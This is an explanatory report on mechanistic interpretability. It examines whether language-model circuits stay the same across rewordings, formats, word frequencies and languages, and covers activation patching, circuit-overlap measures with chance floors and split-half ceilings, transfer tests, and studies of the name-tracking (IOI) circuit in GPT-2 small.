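# Do language model mechanisms stay the same across paraphrases, prompt formats and languages?

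## Circuits, features and what counts as the same mechanism

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model computes its output. They do this by examining and altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Usually they pick a task, write prompts that pose it, and look for the parts of the model that perform the task on those prompts.

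One task can take many forms. Someone might reword the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as "Which city is Australia's capital?", or make it a multiple-choice item whose answer is "B" instead of "Canberra". A chat program puts the question inside a chat template, the fixed markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. A French speaker types "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?" A decent model answers every version correctly, but it may or may not use the same mechanism each time. If it does, an explanation worked out on one version covers the others. Otherwise, the researcher has explained only one surface form of the task (its wording, layout, answer format and language).

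Language models often behave differently when a prompt is reworded, which is a reason to doubt that their internal mechanisms stay the same. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) gave three models 677 school maths problems, each as written and with a change that doesn't affect the answer. They swapped the characters' names in 341 pairs and reformatted the numbers in the other 336, so that "$5" became "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model got the original right and the variant wrong. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 28.8% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Mistral-7B on 45.1%, and in all three, changing the number format caused roughly twice as many flips as changing the names. These figures are not the net loss in accuracy, because they leave out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the change. The models are also small, at seven or eight billion parameters,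 so the rates can't be assumed to hold for much larger ones.

A changed answer shows that the model's internal computation differed, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it stayed the same, because a model could reach the same answer through two different mechanisms.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list then travels up through the model's layers, and it has a name, the residual stream. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel. Each part of the model reads from the stream and adds its own output back in, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

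$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the token's starting list, and the other terms are what the attention and MLP parts of each layer added. Because this is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and see how this affects the answer.

A component is either an attention head or an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can look back to, gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query, and copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that contains "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. An attention head at the second "Aunt"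 looks back to the word that followed the first one and copies "Sally" forward as the prediction. This is an induction head, and it relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the token after it. An MLP block applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. MLP blocks often retrieve the facts a model has stored.

When one component uses the output of an earlier one, the connection between them is called an edge. The induction head, its helper and the edge between them make up a small circuit, meaning a set of components and edges that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on some task. Barez and colleagues explain that, in practice, researchers define the task by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and count the circuit a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The evidence for a circuit therefore covers only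 the surface forms in the dataset. If the dataset contains only English sentences in one pattern, researchers need a further experiment to find out whether the circuit does anything for French.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Components are coarse units. Individual neurons inside an MLP block are finer, but many respond to several things with no obvious relation to each other. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron then contributes to representing many properties. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

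Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that each represent one property of the input or of the upcoming output. One direction might represent "this text is in French", and another "the next word is a city". To count as a feature, a direction should be active when its property applies, and strengthening or suppressing it should also change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

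The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry that survives goes with one direction, and a researcher guesses its meaning from the texts on which it runs highest.

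The features found in a model depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model, so comparisons between prompts need care. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that individual features can change from one training run of the autoencoder to the next, even when the wider subspaces they occupy stay the same. If a French and an English prompt activate the same feature, this has been shown only for one autoencoder's features, and the comparison is worth repeating with another autoencoder.

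### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers mostly use activation patching: they replace an internal activation with the one from another prompt and see what it causes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

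1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. It favours "Paris".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. It favours "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

If the third run swings back towards "Paris", the component matters for the answer. To put a number on the swing, take the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome" in each run and call this difference LD. Then

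$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it brought back the full preference for "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a map of the ones that count.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching detects only the parts of a model that handle what differs between two prompts, so the circuit a researcher finds depends on the pair chosen. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Replacing the Louvre prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language, so the experiment finds the parts that track language. The parts that recall the fact may well be the same in both runs, in which case patching would miss them. Heimersheim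 and Nanda also warn that patching results are evidence only about the prompts in the experiment, which is much of the reason for asking whether mechanisms stay the same when surface form changes.

The direction of the patch also affects which components a researcher finds. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components must both be right before a third can produce the answer, restoring only one of them does nothing, but corrupting either one is enough to lose the answer, so the two experiments identify different components. Some models also have backup heads, which take over part of the job when a researcher disables the usual head, making that head look less important than it is.

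Even the method of corrupting the prompt affects the results. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda tried adding random noise to the tokens that name a landmark and, separately, swapping in another landmark. The noise gave a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with the swap. A researcher who traces one circuit with noise and another with swapped words could easily mistake the difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

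Han and colleagues used patching to look for where their maths failures arose. For 60 flipped problems per model, they copied activations layer by layer from the run on the original problem into the run on the variant, at the tokens where the two diverged. This rescued 43 of the 60 problems in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that the error passes through a few specific layers in Llama-3 and spreads across many in the other two models.

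That reading is plausible for Llama-3 but less so for the other models. In Qwen, zeroing the output of a single MLP block corrected 29 of the same 60 answers, which is odd if restoring the original activations at any one layer corrected none. Zeroing puts a network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so some of those corrections may be luck. The analysis also covers only the point where the model gives its final answer, and a model that works through a problem in steps can go wrong well before that.

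Swapping a whole component is imprecise when the property of interest takes up only a few directions inside it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search as a method that learns a rotation of the activation space. The method swaps only a few of the rotated coordinates between two prompts, then rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that these swaps change the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

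### Levels at which two mechanisms can be the same

With these parts to hand, "the same thing inside" splits into several claims.

| Level | Two prompts match when |
|---|---|
| Output | the model gives the same answer to both |
| Components | the same attention heads and MLP blocks matter for both |
| Edges | the same connections between those components matter |
| Signals or features | the same content passes along the connections |
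| Algorithm | the model takes the same steps, whichever parts carry them out |

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes a similar list for comparing different models, which includes position, function and relations to other components. Comparing models is harder in one respect, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The third head of layer 5 in one model has no special relation to the third head of layer 5 in another. Two prompts run through the same model share every head, so a researcher can check whether the same head matters for both.

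Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. For example, a model completes both "The capital of Australia is" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia. The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". It has to recall the fact for the first prompt but could simply copy the word from the second, and copying may well use other components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) set up a similar contrast by training small transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised pairing when they saw another. When they disabled components in six of these models, they found that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

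The same components can also do their job on different information. To see how, it helps to look at what makes a head attend where it does. A head's score for looking from position d back to position s is

$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s$$

where the x's are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Ω breaks down into pairs of directions, and an earlier component can steer the head by writing along one of them. What it writes there is a signal. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced signals in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the right next word is "Mary". One head in layer 9 brings the right name to the output whether that name came first or second. When it came second, the head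 received a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were vaguer cues about sentence structure. A list of components would show that head in both circuits and miss the difference. The labels come from another language model, so their exact wording is only suggestive, but the signals also differed when Franco and colleagues compared them numerically.

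Conversely, two circuits can have different edges but implement the same algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, some map must match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Researchers can then score the match by the share of prompt pairs for which swapping activations between the prompts produces the output that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls this measure interchange intervention accuracy.

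Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges perform different computations, using a copying task in which a model reads a sequence like A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Across five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and the rare-token circuits were larger. But a circuit from one frequency band worked on prompts from the others, and in the four larger models the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands didn't hurt performance either. Some of the difference in edges came from the search method, since the edges also changed when the researchers drew new tokens from the same band and traced the circuit again.

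## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

Most comparisons between circuits start by counting the parts they have in common. Suppose a researcher traces one circuit on English prompts and another on French ones, and calls the two sets of parts A and B. The Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union or IoU, divides the number of parts in both by the number in either:

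$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two circuits of 20 attention heads each that share 10 heads contain 30 different heads between them, so their index is 10/30, or about 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its heads with the other.

The index can be computed over components or edges, and the two results often differ. Two circuits with the same six heads have a component index of 1, but their edge index can be close to 0 if the heads are connected differently. Differences in size also lower the index. A circuit of 3 edges that lies wholly inside a circuit of 12 scores 3/12, or 0.25, so a low score may just mean that one search stopped earlier than the other.

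### The chance floor and the split-half ceiling

Two circuits would share some parts even if a researcher picked them at random. Say the model has N parts and each circuit contains k of them. Any given part of A has a k/N chance of also being in B, so on average the circuits share k²/N parts. Together they contain 2k parts minus the ones counted twice. Dividing one by the other gives the chance floor:

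$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

The sign is ≈ because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small here.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so N is 144. Two random sets of 26 heads overlap by about 26/262, or 0.10. For random sets of 72 heads, half the total, the overlap is about 72/216, or 0.33. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore well above chance for two 26-head circuits but is what chance alone would produce for two 72-head circuits. Edge circuits usually include only a few percent of a very large number of edges, so their chance overlap is much lower, about 0.015 for circuits with 3% of the edges.

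The same correction applies to finer comparisons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use a small set of directions to describe what each component does on a task, and score how much the directions for two tasks overlap. They count a score as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the scores for random sets of directions of the same size. To find the directions, they average the model's gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, so that effects peculiar to one wording cancel out. This averaging is sensible for describing the task, but it would hide a mechanism that the model uses for only some of the wordings.

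A comparison also needs an upper reference point, because circuits rarely match perfectly even when the surface form stays the same. A researcher can split the English prompts into two random halves, trace a circuit on each, and compute their overlap, which is called the split-half ceiling. If English and French overlap by 0.45, the change of language has made little difference when the ceiling is 0.48, but 0.45 is a large drop when the ceiling is 0.90. All the circuits in the comparison should come from the same number of prompts, since tracing the halves on fewer prompts would make their circuits noisier and the ceiling too low.

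The floor and the ceiling can be put into one number:

$$J_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{ceiling}} - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The score is 0 when two circuits overlap no more than random sets would, and 1 when they overlap as much as two tracings of the same circuit. It can go slightly above 1 because the overlap between two such tracings is itself an estimate.

### Faithfulness and the transfer test

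Overlap is about which parts two circuits contain. Whether those parts do the job is a separate matter, and researchers test it by disabling everything outside the circuit. Let m be the model's average score on the task, for example the raw score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with only circuit C working, and m(∅) for the model with every part disabled. Then

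$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 4.4, the disabled model 0.4 and the circuit 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.4)/(4.4 − 0.4), or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts left out of the circuit lowered the full model's score for the right answer.

A researcher can disable a part by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, or replacing it with its value on a corrupted prompt (resample ablation). The choice can change the result. Papers also use "faithfulness" for different quantities. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose copying circuits were mentioned above, use it for the distance between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, so lower is better, and they report the circuit's accuracy separately.

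In a transfer test, the researcher traces a circuit under one condition and measures its faithfulness on prompts from another. The table gives two invented cases in which every circuit has 20 components.

| Invented case | Components shared | Overlap | A's circuit on A | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap, full transfer | 5 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
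| High overlap, no transfer | 18 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The overlap alone could be misleading in both rows. The top row could come from a model with several interchangeable routes to the answer, where the search kept one route under condition A and another under condition B. In the bottom row, the circuits differ by only two components each, but those two might be the heads that find the right word in the prompt, and without them the other 18 would lack the input they need.

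Transfer tests also need controls. A circuit that contains most of the model will work on almost any prompt, so the circuits have to be small, and it helps to check that random circuits of the same size fail. Each circuit should also be tested on the other's prompts, because a larger circuit may contain everything a smaller one needs while the smaller one lacks something the larger one needs.

### Tracing edges with gradients

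Activation patching needs a separate run of the model to measure each edge's effect, and even Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, has 80,581 edges. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of patching each edge from only a few runs. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly.

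1. Choose a clean prompt x, a corrupted prompt x′, and a score L such as the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component u, written a_u(x) and a_u(x′).
3. Blend the prompts' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer), for example at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% clean. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of L at the input of every component.
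4. For the edge from u to v, average the gradients at v's input and multiply by the change in u's output between the two prompts.
5. Average the scores over all the prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest ones.

With z and z′ for the embeddings of the two prompts and m for the number of blends, the score in step 4 is

$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

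An older version, plain EAP, uses only the gradient at the clean prompt. If the model is already certain of its answer there, a small change to an activation hardly moves the score, so the gradient is close to zero and an important edge can get a low score. The model is less certain at some of the blends.

The estimate is still rough, and it scores each edge separately, so the top edges may not form a working circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. On their copying task, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges recovered 2–15%, and needed up to five times as many edges to recover half.

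### How much circuits vary under resampling and paraphrase

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the prompts change. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: name tracking, subject–verb agreement, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. They varied the prompts in three ways and computed the average edge overlap between the resulting circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

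| Change to the prompts | Mean edge overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts of the original kind did. This result alone gives no sign that the models switched mechanisms when the wording changed. However, the rows don't cover quite the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. An average over models and tasks could also hide a case where rewording mattered.

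The low figure for resampling is harder to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more stable when the prompts shift. But new prompts also introduce sampling noise. Part of the reason may be that a dataset resampled with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places.

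Some of the noise comes from the model and some from the approximation. For name tracking in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly by patching it. The standard deviation of an edge's true effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so an edge can easily fall on either side of the cut-off by chance.

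The search settings affect the overlap at least as much as the prompts do. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one change of settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086. On name tracking in the same model, the different settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. When circuits reproduce so little of the model's behaviour, their overlap reflects the search more than the model. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average overlap under resampling with every circuit, which would give readers a ceiling of the kind described above.

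### High overlap between unrelated tasks

Circuits for unrelated tasks will share far more components than random sets would, because some components matter for nearly everything a model does. Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, name tracking, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

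Circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent within a task, with the task circuit covering a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit. But the circuits of two different tasks also overlapped by an average of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two randomly chosen tenths of a model. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other tasks' circuits did. Li and Subramani call this difference the specificity gap.

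MLP blocks make up much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text, and the other two pick out relevant words regardless of the task. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on individual neurons inside the MLP blocks and got almost the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons now lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's neurons did, but the neurons that recurred across half the prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where they tried them.

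If a model's English and French circuits for addition overlap by 0.6 at the level of components, the shared components might do arithmetic, or they might just be general-purpose ones that the model also uses for science questions. The overlap between unrelated tasks is therefore a better baseline than the overlap between random sets of components, at least for component circuits. At the level of neurons, even two English prompts for the same task may have circuits that share very few neurons, so a low overlap between English and French isn't necessarily due to the change of language.

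Circuits also have to be traced with the same method for their overlap to be comparable. Li and Subramani repeated their tracing with relevance patching, which computes the gradients under different rules. For the same task in the same model, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23, less than the circuits for two different tasks overlapped under EAP-IG. The specificity gap was slightly wider with relevance patching, at 5.4 points. Their models had at most four billion parameters, and none of the tasks required a long answer or several steps of reasoning, so the results may differ for larger models on harder problems.

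### Comparing importance scores with circuit stability

The Jaccard index depends on a yes-or-no decision about every edge, and an edge just above the cut-off counts fully while one just below it doesn't count at all. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by giving every edge e a score, its average effect on the model's performance:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

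Here x is a prompt, y is the right answer, L is a measure of performance and M₋ₑ is the model with edge e disabled. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, he ranks the edges by score in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Circuit stability builds on this comparison. A researcher divides a task into subtasks, picks two at random and correlates their soft circuits. A model is stable on the task if the average correlation exceeds some threshold for every division the researcher considers.

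Sun tried this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by how many digits each of the two numbers had. When he treated soft circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6 as equivalent, the subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, and in some cases Gemma's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. A model that used the commutativity of addition would treat both orders alike. Swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum, so it is close to a change of surface form, but it affected both the model's internals and its answers.

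The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold, ranging from one group of all 64 subtasks at 0.4 to a separate group for each subtask near 1. A correlation of 0.6, like a Jaccard index, is hard to interpret without a ceiling. The ranking covers more than 79,000 edges, most of which probably have almost no effect. Their order may be mostly noise, but it counts as much as the order of the few edges that matter. The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation across subtasks, so it doesn't show whether one causes the other.

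### The token-frequency study

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied most of these checks together in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied the copying task, in which a model continues a sequence that has already appeared once in the prompt. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, with 703 lowercase words of matched length in each band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. They used ACDC to trace 75 circuits, three per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew a fresh set of words for each circuit.

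In the table, the overlap between draws from the same band serves as the split-half ceiling. The chance floors come from applying the formula above to the average share of edges the circuits kept.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance floor | Overlap, different bands | Overlap, same band | Circuit accuracy on own band | Circuit accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
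| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, the overlap between circuits from different word-frequency bands is 0.37, but repeating the search on the same band gives only 0.39, so the low overlap is not strong evidence for separate mechanisms. On the rescaled measure, all five models score between 0.94 and 0.97. The remaining difference is small but statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps.

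On average, circuits found in one word-frequency band lost only one to three points of accuracy when tested on words from other bands. The losses differed by direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

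They also started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions and measured how much adding one band's extra edges raised accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 97% here and 81% in the smallest model. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model their effect equals the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. The calculation therefore probably includes every circuit edge outside the core. The ratio still shows that the added edges were useful for all the bands.

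The accuracy that shared edges recover depends on how many of the five conditions an edge must appear in to count as shared. Edges found in all five, the strict core, recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The figure of at least 99% in the four larger models is for edges found in at least three conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Pythia models to redundancy, since a larger model has more interchangeable routes and each is more likely to be missing from at least one of the five circuits. The strict core still contains the familiar copying machinery, including all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that have the attention pattern of an induction head.

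Bayat Makou and colleagues tested internal activations without relying on ACDC. They replaced the model's residual stream at the last position of the prompt with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

### Counting edges the search did not select

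Many studies use source-level evaluation, which makes a circuit look better than it is. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core both ways, its accuracy was higher at source level by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the core barely worked with only its own edges but seemed almost perfect when its components kept all their outgoing edges.

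A transfer test at source level is therefore close to meaningless for large models. Nearly any circuit would pass, because the unselected edges contribute much of the measured performance. The inflation also makes papers harder to compare, since a figure of 90% may describe the selected edges in one paper and a much larger set in another.

### A case where the mechanisms do differ

Tests that all find the bands alike may be unable to detect differences. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same procedure on the six small transformers whose two rules relied on different components, attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall.

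Here circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, against a chance floor of 0.14. On the rescaled measure, 0.21 becomes about 0.11. This puts it at the opposite end of the scale from the Pythia-1.4B result, although the raw overlap there, 0.37, isn't far from 0.21. The two results also differed in transfer. Here the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

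These are tiny networks with two rules designed to differ. In a large pretrained model, two mechanisms might compete or blend, and nobody has shown that the procedure would detect this.

A smaller version of the experiment, using subject–verb agreement, gave similar results to the copying task. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws from one band, or slightly more in Pythia-410M. Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger than common-word circuits, and in four of the five models transfer worked better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. This fits the idea that the earlier imbalance came from circuit size.

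### Differences the tests could miss

In the copying task, circuits were slightly more accurate on their own band in all five models, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this comes from using corrupted activations to disable edges, because the advantage almost disappeared when they set the edges to zero instead. That is possible, but zeroing also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage. The researchers calculate that the transfer test would reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

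ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt at once. If a model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another position for common ones, the two circuits would look identical and transfer perfectly. Differences in the content passed along an edge, or between features inside one component, could also go unnoticed.

Word frequency did have one effect, found outside the circuit comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes a model's middle layers into words, to see how early the final prediction formed. It formed 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common words. The same circuit can apparently produce its result at different depths, and measuring overlap or transfer would not reveal this.

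Changing word frequency is also mild compared with the other changes this report covers, since only the words in the slots differ. The study is good evidence that a low overlap needn't mean a different mechanism. But when two languages or two answer formats show a low overlap, the transfer test has to be run again for that pair, because the model may really be using a different mechanism.

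## Reordering and rewording an English name-tracking task

The copying experiments changed only the words that filled a prompt's slots. Researchers have also changed the sentence around the slots, often using a name-tracking task called indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The answer stays the same if "John and Mary" replaces "Mary and John", or if "while" replaces "when", so researchers can vary the order and the wording separately.

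### The original circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made the original claim about how a model does this task. They generated prompts for GPT-2 small from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads does most of the work in three steps:

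1. Find all the names in the text so far.
2. Drop any name that has occurred twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

The table shows how the main classes of head process the example sentence. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | that "John" came just before |
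| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | that this name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | much the same, found through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to both "Johns" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | the name they still attend to, "Mary" |

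Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The remaining eight are backups for the name movers.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect along chosen routes and leaves its other effects unchanged. They also checked what the heads do. For example, when they passed a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

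The evidence is weaker on whether the circuit works the same way in every wording. The main figures pool all 15 templates, which could hide differences between them. Wang and colleagues also kept the wording fixed when they disabled a head, replacing its output with its average over prompts from the same template that used three unrelated names. This average doesn't indicate which name occurs twice, but it keeps whatever is constant in the template, such as the grammatical role of each position. The isolated circuit therefore still received information about the sentence's layout from the disabled heads.

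The set of heads identified as important can also be smaller than 26. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) applied ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, to the same task. One run kept only nine heads, all among the 26, and these were enough to complete the task.

### Prompts that repeat both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where the three steps should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so dropping every repeated name leaves no answer. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most repeated name. A circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

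These variants add information about Mary as well as changing the wording, but the right answer is still "Mary". The table shows the average lead of the right name over the wrong one on 200 prompts of each kind. The last column covers new circuits that Nainani and colleagues later found for the variants.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
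| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

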